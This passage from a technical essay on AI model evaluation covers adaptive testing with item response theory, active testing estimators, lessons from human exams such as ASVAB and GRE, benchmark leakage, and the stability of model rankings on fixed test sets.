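that makes the shared part agree. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* uses this even within a benchmark, calibrating blocks of at least 100 items separately and aligning them through the models that answered all of them. Across benchmarks, linking also assumes that both measure the same ability and that item difficulties stay put as models change.

Some researchers want a scale that predicts performance on tasks nobody has tested yet. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, concede that a system meant to drive a car safely should be tested on driving. But they would measure spatial reasoning to predict how well a system will navigate, recognise rotated shapes and draw up engineering blueprints. Most of their evidence that such traits predict outcomes comes from people, including studies of school grades and health. For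 AI, they cite an analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks, in which three factors accounted for much of the variation. That analysis describes existing results and does not test a prediction about new tasks.

Wang and colleagues insist that testers validate any such measure on AI systems, and warn that reversing the order of questions in a personality test can substantially change a language model's answers. An ability estimate from one benchmark therefore only summarises performance on that benchmark until someone shows that it predicts performance beyond it. Expected accuracy is the right quantity for a decision about a known set of cases. Ability is the better quantity to estimate when the tests must change over time and the testers can check the links between them.

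### Reconstructing the average through the IRT model

A tester can also run an adaptive test and convert the result back into an average score. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, introduced the usual formula, called performance-IRT or p-IRT. It keeps the observed results for the tested items and fills in the others with the IRT model's predictions at the estimated ability:

estimated score = (Σ y over tested items + Σ P(θ̂) over untested items) / N

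Suppose the evenly spread bank above has 1,000 items, and a model of ability 2 gets 25 of 50 adaptively chosen items right. The IRT model predicts about 757 right answers among the other 950, so the estimated score is (25 + 757)/1,000, or about 78%. She and Lin use p-IRT for their adaptive tests.

Almost all of this estimate comes from predictions. If they are biased for a new model, more answers make the ability estimate more precise, but the bias shrinks only as tested items replace predicted ones. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which the IRT model overstates success on untested items by 5 percentage points and the true accuracy is about 75%. It leaves out the error in the ability estimate.

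| Items tested out of 1,000 | Bias of p-IRT (points) | Standard error of a random sample (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Even this faulty reconstruction may be more accurate than a random sample at 50 items, but it is clearly less accurate at 200. The adaptive test's standard error would not reveal the problem. Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly, as model C did.

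Their remedy, gp-IRT, blends p-IRT with a direct average of the tested items. The direct average gets the weight

λ = b² / (σ²/n + b²)

where b is now the estimated bias of the IRT predictions, σ² is the variance of the results from item to item and n is the number of items tested. With a bias of 5 points and σ² = 0.1875, the weight on the direct average is 0.40 for 50 items and 0.73 for 200. However, the direct average must come from a random or representative subset, which the items of an ordinary adaptive test are not. The blend therefore suits fixed short tests. Polo and colleagues estimate b from earlier models, so a new kind of failure would not show up in it.

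### Random selection with known probabilities

Survey statisticians can also correct an unrepresentative sample without a correct model of the answers. If a program selects items at random with unequal but known probabilities, the tester can weight each result in inverse proportion to its item's chance of selection. For an item drawn with probability q from a bank of N items, the weight is 1/(Nq).

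If a bank has 900 routine items, of which a model gets 95% right, and 100 contentious ones, of which it gets half right, the model's accuracy on the whole bank is 90.5%. A program that draws contentious items 20% of the time, twice their share of the bank, would get 86% right answers from the model on average. Weighting routine items by 1.125 and contentious ones by 0.5 brings the average back to 90.5% (0.8 × 1.125 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5).

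Weighting works only if every item has some chance of being picked. A program that always picks the most informative item gives all the others a probability of zero, and no weight can correct for items it could never have picked. Picking at random from the five most informative items, as ATLAS does, has the same problem.

Weighting removes the bias, but badly chosen sampling probabilities can make the estimate noisier than one from a plain random sample. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) worked out how to choose them well when a model's predictions are easy to get but the correct labels are expensive, for instance because an expert has to supply them. Ideally, the tester would sample each case in proportion to the model's loss on it, which measures how wrong the prediction is. The loss is unknown until the case is labelled, so a second model, called the surrogate,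 predicts it.

Because their method never draws the same case twice, its weights are a little more complicated. For draw m out of M they are

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

If every remaining case is equally likely to be picked, or once the tester has labelled the whole pool, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is the ordinary average. On image classifiers, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In one experiment, using the tested network's own uncertainty instead of a separate surrogate did worse than random sampling, presumably because the network was confident about some of its mistakes.

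Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. Their surrogate is a language model, sometimes much smaller than the one under test, that is given a few labelled examples in its prompt and needs no further training. Across four text-classification datasets, the median error in estimating the loss was 32% lower than with random sampling. An alternative estimator that, like p-IRT, relies on predicted results instead of observed ones usually did much worse with such crude surrogates.

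Wrong labels caused the one clear failure, on a set of film reviews. The surrogate steered the test towards cases with a high expected loss. Three quarters of the 45 cases where the tested model's loss was highest had the wrong label. Removing the high-loss cases fixed the problem. A plain random sample would have included the mislabelled cases only in proportion to their number.

On most benchmarks the answers already exist and the main cost is running the model. Wu, Nair and Candès address this with factorised active querying, which brings IRT-style prediction and weighting together. They first fit a model of the same form as multidimensional IRT to the answers of earlier models. For each new item drawn, they then calculate

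(average prediction over the whole bank) + (z − p̂)/(Nq)

where z is the observed result, 1 or 0, and p̂ the predicted chance of success on that item. The final estimate is the average of these values. The first term alone would be a reconstruction much like p-IRT, with the same bias. The second term measures how wrong the predictions are on items drawn with known probabilities, and on average it cancels that bias exactly. Poor predictions make the result less precise but not systematically too high or too low.

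The best sampling probabilities are proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so the program favours items with uncertain results, as an adaptive test does, but less sharply. In the example of routine and contentious items, with predictions of 95% and 50% respectively, about a fifth of the draws are contentious items, and the tester needs about 30% fewer items than with plain random sampling. In practice, Wu and colleagues also spread 5% of the probability evenly over the whole bank and, early on, favour items from which the program can learn about the new model.

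Wu and colleagues tested this method on stored results for about 4,400 language models, using the older half as history and the newer half as test cases. With complete records for the older models, the method needed only a fifth to a quarter as many items as random sampling to reach the same precision, and its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Coverage was also stable for the newest models, which p-IRT does not guarantee. The gain depends on the available records. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the method had no past answers to those questions, only predictions carried over from another benchmark. There it matched the precision of random sampling with at most 1.32 times as many items. Without useful history, Wu and colleagues expect no improvement over random sampling.

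Their interval is valid for a number of items chosen beforehand and relies on a large-sample approximation. A tester who wants to watch the result and stop once it is precise enough needs a stricter guarantee. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines active selection with confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the tester checks them. An adaptive test can therefore choose items based on the answers so far, stop early and still report average accuracy, provided that it selects items partly at random and records each item's selection probability.

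## What exams for people showed

Testing agencies have used adaptive tests to help decide who may join the US armed forces, enter graduate school or work as a nurse. Their experience is the longest record of the method in use. Adaptive tests needed fewer items than fixed tests, as predicted, but the agencies also encountered problems that the formulas for choosing items don't account for.

### From prototypes to national programmes

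Some early adaptive tests, such as Lord's flexilevel test, could be given on paper. In 1979 the US military began work on a computerised adaptive version of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), the set of tests it uses to select recruits and assign them to jobs. According to the Defense Manpower Data Center's *CAT-ASVAB Technical Bulletin #1* (2006), no computer then on the market could run the test. By 1984 three contractors had built suitable machines, but ordinary microcomputers had become good enough and cheaper, so the military used those instead. They were still slow, so the program saved time by looking up the most informative item in a table prepared in advance for 37 levels of ability.

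Building the item bank was a large project. Writers produced about 3,600 items in nine subjects, and the developers tried them on about 21,000 recruits. They kept 2,118 items and calibrated these on the answers of about 116,000 applicants, or roughly 2,700 answers per item.

Civilian exams followed in the 1990s. The Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE graduate admission test, gave about 100,000 computer-based tests in 1994. In 1999 it gave about a million, and the GRE and GMAT were available only on computer (Education Week, 1999). The NCLEX, the US licensing exam for nurses, became adaptive in 1994 and can stop once a candidate is clearly above or below the passing standard.

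### The measured saving

The military tested the method before adopting it. From 1982 to 1984, 7,518 recruits who were about to train for one of 23 military jobs took both paper tests and an experimental adaptive version. The adaptive version predicted their success in training as well as the paper version did, with about 40% fewer items.

A randomised trial of 2,090 male Navy recruits followed in 1988 and 1989. One group took two different forms of the adaptive test, five weeks apart, and the other took two paper forms. Many recruits missed the second session, and the researchers removed others who had evidently not tried, leaving 687 in each group. The correlation between a group's first and second scores is the test's reliability, which would be 1 if scores contained no random error.

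| Subject | Adaptive items | Paper items | Adaptive reliability | Paper reliability | Paper items needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Science | 15 | 25 | 0.843 | 0.735 | 48 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | 15 | 30 | 0.826 | 0.773 | 42 |
| Word Knowledge | 15 | 35 | 0.832 | 0.811 | 40 |
| Paragraph Comprehension | 10 | 15 | 0.535 | 0.475 | 19 |
| Auto and Shop Information | 20 | 25 | 0.891 | 0.776 | 59 |
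| Mathematics Knowledge | 15 | 25 | 0.883 | 0.819 | 42 |
| Mechanical Comprehension | 15 | 25 | 0.749 | 0.703 | 32 |
| Electronics Information | 15 | 20 | 0.727 | 0.648 | 29 |

The last column comes from the Spearman–Brown formula. Making a test k times as long with similar items changes its reliability from ρ to

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In General Science, the paper test would have to be 1.94 times as long, or about 48 items, to raise its reliability from 0.735 to the 0.843 of the 15-item adaptive test. By this measure, the adaptive test needed 48% to 69% fewer items for the same precision, close to the 40% to 65% that the theory gives for a fixed test with evenly spread difficulties. The gain in reliability was statistically significant in all eight subjects except Word Knowledge and Paragraph Comprehension.

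Adaptive selection may not account for all of the improvement, because the developers had chosen the adaptive items from a much larger set and favoured those with high discrimination. A new paper test made from the same items might also have beaten the old one. ROAR-CAT, a recent reading test, allows a cleaner comparison because adaptive and random selection drew on the same kind of items. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test reached a reliability of 0.9 with 75 adaptively chosen items, compared with 125 random ones. That is again a saving of 40%, although a well-chosen fixed test would probably have needed fewer than 125.

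The military's simulations correctly predicted that the adaptive test would be more reliable than the paper one, but they greatly overestimated the reliability of both. For Paragraph Comprehension, the simulated reliability was about 0.85 for the adaptive test and 0.76 for the paper test, compared with 0.54 and 0.48 in the trial with recruits. The simulated test takers covered the whole range of ability and always answered as the IRT model predicted. The recruits had already passed the ASVAB to enter the Navy, so they differed less in ability, and some probably made less effort the second time.

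The trial also checked whether the two versions measured the same thing. After correction for random error, adaptive and paper scores correlated almost perfectly in every adaptive subject. Only Coding Speed, a timed test without adaptive selection, had a clearly lower correlation, at 0.86. Some recruits had struggled with its on-screen instructions.

### Memorised questions

A program that always picks the most informative item gives everyone the same first question. The second is one of two, depending on the first answer, and the third is one of at most four. A large share of test takers therefore see the best items, and those who take the test early can tell others what to expect.

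In 1994, the paper version of the GRE ran four times a year with new questions each time, while the computer version ran almost every day and its questions changed less often. Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent about 20 employees to take the computer version and remember what they could. Together they recalled 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). Nancy Cole, the president of ETS, said, "We don't have an infinite supply of questions," and pointed out that coaching firms earned more from paper tests.

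ETS suspended the test for a week and promised to show each question to fewer people. Later versions would have more item pools and hundreds of extra questions, according to *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 1995). ETS also sued Kaplan, which paid $150,000 to settle and agreed not to copy ETS's questions again (Viadero, 1998). An ETS spokesman told The Daily Pennsylvanian that there had been "no chance" of cheating by memorising. But Cole admitted under oath that one or two good memorisers could have given a later test taker a substantial advantage, according to *ETS and Test Cheating* by FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing.

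The military had already developed a way to limit how often each item appears, called the Sympson-Hetter method after its two inventors. The tester sets a ceiling r on the share of test takers who may see an item, then simulates many adaptive tests and records how often the program selects each item, P(S). Each item gets a control value

K = r / P(S) if P(S) is greater than r, and K = 1 otherwise.

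During a test, the program selects the most informative item as usual but gives it only with probability K. Otherwise it sets the item aside for the rest of that test and moves on to the next best. For example, if the ceiling is one third, an item that the program would select for 90% of people gets a K of 0.37. Holding back popular items makes the program select others more often, so the tester repeats the simulation with the new K values until they settle. In simulations of the military's Arithmetic Reasoning test, the most popular item appeared in every test at first, in 56% after one adjustment, and in about 36% after several.

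The loss of precision was very small in Arithmetic Reasoning, but more noticeable for people of average ability in Paragraph Comprehension. The size and make-up of the item bank affect this loss. The military had calibrated about 235 items per subject, but across 15,500 simulated tests with each of the two forms, only 102 items were used from the two Paragraph Comprehension pools combined. The developers had aimed for equal numbers of items at every difficulty, but found they had too many very easy and very hard items and, in two subjects, too few in the middle, where most people are. They advised writing more items of medium difficulty for future banks.

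A ceiling slows memorisers down without stopping them. If each of n people remembers a share m of the items they see, the chance that at least one of them brings back an item shown at rate r is

1 − (1 − rm)ⁿ

If each item is shown to a third of test takers, 20 people who each remember half of what they see would together recall about 97% of those items. Testers therefore also need several item pools and have to replace them regularly. The GRE had further trouble around 2002, when questions appeared on websites in Asia. ETS then spent four years and $12 million on a revised test but dropped the plan because test centres had too few seats, according to The Harvard Crimson's *GRE Revisions Scrapped*.

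### Unbalanced content

Test developers can check a finished fixed test against its content plan. An adaptive program chooses each person's items one at a time, so a gap in content may not become obvious until most of the test is over. Van der Linden (2005), in *Capitalization on item calibration error in computer adaptive testing*, describes this as a basic difference between choosing items in sequence and choosing them all together. One simple solution is to set subject quotas, which he calls spiralling.

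The shadow-test method, which assembles a complete test before selecting each item, can enforce both a content plan and a limit on how often each item is used. In the simulations in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, this method kept every item within its limit and had a negligible effect on the error in the ability estimates. It requires more computation and a bank with enough items of every required kind.

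The military avoided some of the problem by dividing the content before testing began. The paper ASVAB has one test on cars and workshop tools, but the adaptive version splits them into two subjects, each with its own item pool. It also has only one question per reading passage, because answers to several questions about the same passage would not be independent.

### Items that looked better than they were

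An adaptive program tends to pick items whose discrimination has been overestimated, a problem known as capitalisation on chance. Suppose an item's true discrimination is 1.30 but the calibration estimates it at 1.55. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so the item looks (1.55/1.30)² = 1.42 times as informative as it is. Van der Linden and Glas point out in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing* that the problem arises whenever someone uses imperfect estimates to pick the best few of many candidates.

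Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured the effect in simulations based on an English grammar test. They created items with known properties, calibrated them on the answers of 500 or 1,000 simulated people, and gave 20-item tests from banks of 197 or 788 items. With the larger bank and calibration on 500 people, discrimination was overestimated for more than 90% of the items chosen for some average test takers. Over most of the ability range, estimates of the tests' information were too high by 12% to 24% after calibration on 1,000 people and by about 30% after calibration on 500, with a peak near 40%. Tests of randomly chosen items had much less of this problem.

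If a test overstates its information by 30% and stops at a reported standard error of 0.30, the true standard error is about 0.34. The ability estimates were less affected. For people of roughly average ability, the actual errors were about the same whether the calibration sample was 500 or 1,000. They were also smaller than with randomly chosen items, though by less than the adaptive test's reported standard errors implied.

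The effect grows when the bank is large compared with the test, because there are more overestimated items to pick from. In Olea and colleagues' simulations, the bank had at most 39 times as many items as the test. On HellaSwag, ATLAS typically gives about 41 items from a bank of 5,600, which has about 137 times as many items as the test, although ATLAS also has more than 3,000 models for calibration. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated on 102 models, about a fifth of the smallest sample in Olea and colleagues' simulations.

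Matching items on difficulty alone and ignoring discrimination almost removes the bias, but makes ability estimates clearly less accurate. A less drastic method picks items nearly at random at first and gives information more weight as the test goes on. In simulations, it reduced the share of overestimated items by 5 to 10 percentage points for most ability levels, without loss of accuracy. A tester can also calibrate the bank twice on separate groups, then choose items with one set of estimates and score the answers with the other. The Sympson-Hetter method helps only partly, as earlier work by van der Linden and Glas found.

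### Disputes about fairness and the move to blocks

IRT puts people who answered different questions on one scale, but many test takers found this hard to accept or check. The Dartmouth's *New computerized test may be tougher* (1993) reported that students who took the computerised GRE could not see their scored test afterwards, so they could not challenge an answer. One critic told the Daily Bruin (1995) that the first few questions counted for so much that a slow starter had no chance.

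That complaint was partly right. In the two-parameter model, an answer's weight in the final score depends on the item's discrimination, not its position in the test. But an early mistake leads to easier items, which measure a strong test taker less precisely, and a short test leaves few items to correct the score. Test takers also could not skip a question and come back to it, because the program used each answer to choose the next item. The adaptive ASVAB has the same rule.

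Multistage tests address several of these objections by adapting in blocks instead of after every item. Everyone first takes a block of mixed or medium difficulty, and their result determines whether the second block is easier or harder. The GRE moved to this design in 2011, and the digital SAT, introduced in 2023, also uses it. All questions within a GRE section count equally towards the score, according to an ETS reply quoted on Wikipedia's *Talk:Graduate Record Examinations*.

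Test takers can skip questions and change their answers within a block. Experts can read each block before anyone takes it, to check the balance of topics and make sure that no question gives away the answer to another. There are also few enough possible tests to examine every one.

Choosing items in blocks is less precise than choosing them one at a time. Suppose a test has 44 items, all with discrimination a = 1. The first 22 have difficulty 0. The other 22 have difficulty 1 for people who do well in the first half and −1 for the rest. The next table assumes that everyone gets the right second block.

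| Test of 44 items | Standard error at ability 1 | Standard error at ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All items at difficulty 0 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Two blocks | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Every item perfectly matched | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Changing the difficulty once achieves about half of the possible gain in information at ability 1 and about a third at ability 2. More blocks, or a wider choice of second blocks, would achieve more. Exposure also remains a problem because everyone who gets a particular block sees all of it, and the programme needs many parallel versions.

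### What carries over to AI models

Much of the case for short exams is that people get tired, lose interest and remember questions. The military needed two forms with no items in common, and made applicants wait 30 days before retaking the test. A language model with fixed weights doesn't tire, and it retains nothing from earlier items if each one starts a new conversation. A tester can therefore give it the same items again to see how much its answers vary.

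A model can also answer every question in a bank of 5,600, which no person could do. Researchers can therefore compare an adaptive estimate with the full result, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* does, instead of relying on a second short test. Shortening the test matters less for models than for people, because it reduces computing and grading costs but isn't needed to make testing possible.

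Capitalisation on chance and unbalanced content affect adaptive tests of models in the same way, since both come from the selection rule rather than the test taker. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* calls for explicit content balancing, but the procedure it describes selects items by information alone. Giving items in blocks also works for models and saves testers time, since a two-stage test needs two rounds, while an ordinary adaptive test of 40 items needs 40.

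The military checked whether item properties estimated from paper tests still held when people took the test on a computer. Its researchers scored the same answers from nearly 1,000 people twice, once with properties estimated from paper tests and once with properties estimated from computer tests. In the four subjects they tried, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.96 to 0.98. AI testers face a similar question whenever they change the prompt or the tools a model may use.

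Leakage works differently for models and is in some ways worse. In the 1990s John Katzman of the Princeton Review, another test-preparation company, proposed a bank of 10,000 GRE questions, including ones already published, arguing that nobody could memorise so many. The proposal is in Elon University's archive of predictions from that time. A bank of that size would not protect against a language model, which can train on all of it. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives every item and may log it. If logged items get into the training data, they can affect every later version of the model, whereas a person who memorises questions helps only those they tell.

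A fixed benchmark sends every item to each hosted model, while ATLAS, an adaptive test, sends a few dozen. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports an item exposure below 12% and an overlap between tests of 11% to 23%. The overlap suggests that ATLAS relies heavily on some items, although the paper takes these figures as evidence that it makes broad use of the bank. If ATLAS used all 5,600 HellaSwag items equally often, two tests of 41 items would share less than 1% of them on average. For tests of similar length, the average overlap also can't exceed the exposure of the most popular item, so some items must reach about 23% of models or more on at least one benchmark. The 12% is therefore presumably an average and not a maximum. ATLAS chooses at random among the five best items, much like a rule from early ASVAB research that chose the first item from the best five, the second from the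 best four, and so on. The military replaced that rule because it made the sequence less predictable but still overused the most informative items.

An item given to only 12% of models still has a 92% chance of appearing in at least one of 20 independent tests. A developer who tests many versions of a model could soon collect most of the items that matter.

Leaked items can also distort an adaptive test more severely than a fixed one. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the items it receives, all with a = 1 and no guessing, and answers the rest according to its true ability. The program raises the difficulty until the model gets half the items right, which happens when its chance of answering an unmemorised item correctly falls to (0.5 − m)/(1 − m). With m = 0.2, that chance is 0.375 and the ability estimate is about 0.5 units too high. With m = 0.4, the estimate is about 1.6 units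 too high. Once m reaches 0.5, the model gets at least half the items right at any difficulty, so the estimate rises until the bank has no harder items. On a fixed test, memorising half the items would cause a serious but limited error, raising a true accuracy of 50% to 75%.

Secrecy is the standard defence in exams for people. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, note that secure programmes publish their test specifications and evidence of validity but keep the questions and answer keys secret, because a question that has circulated no longer measures what it did. AI researchers usually publish their questions so that others can repeat their work, as the ATLAS team did with its calibrated item banks. Models would be less likely to train on a secret bank, but outsiders could not check its answer keys for errors, which was also the students'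 objection to the GRE in 1993.

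## How stable model rankings are on fixed test sets

A fixed test set can rank models correctly even when their scores do not carry over to other data. The case for replacing it would be strongest if rankings of the same models kept changing. Researchers have looked for such changes by collecting a new sample from the same source, re-splitting the data at random, comparing heavily reused items with unused ones, and testing the same models on another benchmark for the same skill.

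### New images for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for about ten years. CIFAR-10 has small images in 10 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the same collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and hired online workers to check them using similar instructions.

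All the models were less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their order hardly changed. On ImageNet, the top model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, though the two had been only 0.4 points apart on the old images and both scored 72.2% on the new ones.

Sampling error cannot explain the drop, since it is at most about 1 point with 10,000 images. The later models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had fitted their models to the old test images, because more tuning had gone into them. Each point of accuracy gained on the old images came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. Recht and colleagues could not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount, but they think it more likely that the new images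 were slightly harder.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" compares three versions of a new ImageNet test set to measure how much the choice of images matters. On the version made from the images that workers had most often matched to the class, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set. On the version that matched the original set's mix of clear and less clear images, it was 12 points lower. The labels in both versions were checked by hand. The 14-point difference is about as large as the gap between the best and worst networks tested, excluding AlexNet (2012) and a few networks of similar accuracy.

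To show how scores could fall so far without changing the order, they suggest a simple model in which each classifier has a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This is the Rasch model with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier's accuracy is

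Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Making all the images harder by the same amount therefore lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) equally for every classifier. The next table converts some of the published accuracies to this scale.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop in Φ⁻¹(accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
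| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy drops differ widely in percentage points but are nearly identical on the skill scale. Recht and colleagues warn against treating their model as the true explanation. Still, the pattern supports reporting each model's ability when test sets change, whether or not test items are selected adaptively.

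### Different random splits

Many language datasets come with a standard split that every researcher uses. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) checked whether models rank the same on a standard split as on random ones. They chose nine part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on. Each had claimed the best result of its time on the same newspaper articles, and six still ran. They reproduced the published ranking on the standard split, then retrained and retested the six on 20 random splits. They did the same with OntoNotes, which contains much of the same text with new labels.

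| Newer tagger and its predecessor | Lead on the standard split (points) | Significant lead, original labels | Significant lead, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins over TnT | 0.68 | 20 of 20 splits | 20 of 20 splits |
| LAPOS over Collins | 0.08 | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Stanford over LAPOS | 0.13 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NLP4J over Stanford | 0.07 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Flair over NLP4J | 0.32 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

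Most of the ranking held, but the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS almost disappeared. On OntoNotes, Stanford did worse than LAPOS in 14 of the 20 splits. Its lead on the standard split had been statistically significant and nearly twice as large as NLP4J's lead over Stanford, yet NLP4J's lead held up. A significance test on one split therefore predicted poorly which small leads would last. One reason may be that the test treats every word as independent, although words from the same sentence or article are not. Each new split also changes the training data, so some of the variation comes from training, and choosing better test items would not remove it.

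Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits are too easy. On seven language tasks, they compared random splits with new samples of text that a user would expect the model to handle, such as articles from another news agency, tweets from the following day, or headlines from a later year. Random splits gave overly optimistic results on all seven tasks. In a task that involved detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, a model made 81% fewer errors than a simple baseline on random splits, but 45% fewer on new books.

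The ranking could change too. Søgaard and colleagues removed the layer of a tagger that accounts for neighbouring labels. The simpler tagger did worse on random splits (0.952 against 0.962, again as a share of the baseline's errors removed) but significantly better on the new articles (0.930 against 0.927).

The new samples used by Søgaard and colleagues differ more from the training data than those of Recht and colleagues, so part of the drop reflects a change of source. But users face such changes all the time, and more random splits of the old data would not reveal them. Søgaard and colleagues recommend several independently collected test sets. Where that is impossible, they suggest making the split deliberately hard, for example by putting the longest sentences in the test set. Even their hardest splits gave more optimistic estimates than the new samples on four of the seven tasks.

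### Repeated use of one test set

Anyone who picks the best of many models by their scores on one test set will tend to pick a lucky one. If someone fixes k models before seeing any scores on n items, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most

2k exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / (2n))

which grows in proportion to √(log k / n) when k is large. With 10,000 items, ε is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. A large test set can therefore serve a great many models, as long as nobody uses the scores to design the next one.

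Researchers do use the scores, and then the error can grow as fast as √(k/n). Suppose a participant in a competition with 10,000 yes/no items submits 1,000 sets of coin-flip answers. The luckiest set would score about 51.6%. The participant could then reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50% and take the majority answer to each item across all 1,000 sets. The majority answers would score about 60%, but the same method would get only half of new items right.

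*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that prevents this. It shows a participant a new score only if the score beats their previous best by a set margin, and rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Nearly all the coin-flip sets would get the same score, so the participant would not know which ones to reverse. Because a score can improve by the margin only a limited number of times, the leaderboard's error is at most of order (log k / n)^(1/3), whatever the participants try. No method can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log k / n). The drawback is that participants learn nothing about models that fail to improve. The guarantee is also of little use for small test sets, where *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness of the Ladder leads to severe overfitting.

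In practice, researchers seem to overfit much less than they could. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle normally splits the test items at random into a public part, used for the scores shown during the competition, and a private part, used to decide the winner. If participants had overfitted to the public part, their private scores would be lower than their public ones.

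Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but five, the average gap between public and private scores was within about 2 points, and public scores were higher about as often as private ones. The five exceptions had other problems: one did not have a properly random split, one used recordings from only seven people, and three had a public or private part of 209 items or fewer. The top 10% of submissions showed signs of mild overfitting, typically of less than 1 point. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test items. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic, but it presents competitions chosen for their large gaps, so they do not show how common such gaps are.

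The Kaggle study compared scores and, by design, left out rankings. When many submissions have nearly the same score, small random errors can move a submission many places even without overfitting, so stable scores do not guarantee a stable order at the top.

One reason for the mild overfitting is that models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If they made their mistakes independently, the figure would be 62%. Chance in the choice of test images affects the scores of similar models in much the same way, so testing another one adds little to the risk of a misleading score.

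The general formula is also too cautious. For ImageNet's 50,000 images and a maximum error of 1 percentage point, it allows only about 550 models to be tested. An exact calculation for models with 75.6% accuracy raises the limit to 257,397, and accounting for the similarity between models raises that about fourfold. These figures hold only if nobody chooses models by looking at earlier scores.

Small test sets have much less protection. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition on reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The formula gives an error of up to 25 points for those numbers, even for models fixed in advance.

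### Contradictory rankings of language models

The image classifiers and most of the taggers learned from the same training data as their competitors. Language models learn from different and often secret collections of text, which may include material much like a given benchmark. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) examined how these differences in training data affect rankings, using 24 benchmarks and 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

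Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. Agreement was only slightly higher between benchmarks for the same skill, with a τ of 0.55 for the two mathematics benchmarks. Sampling error was not the main cause of disagreement, at least for the two question-answering benchmarks shown in detail, since many disagreements remained after the rankings were made as similar as the confidence intervals allowed.

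Zhang and colleagues then gave all the models equal preparation by training each one further, before each test, on up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training data. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the average τ reached 0.76, or agreement on 88% of model pairs. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose to 0.84. A single factor now accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%.

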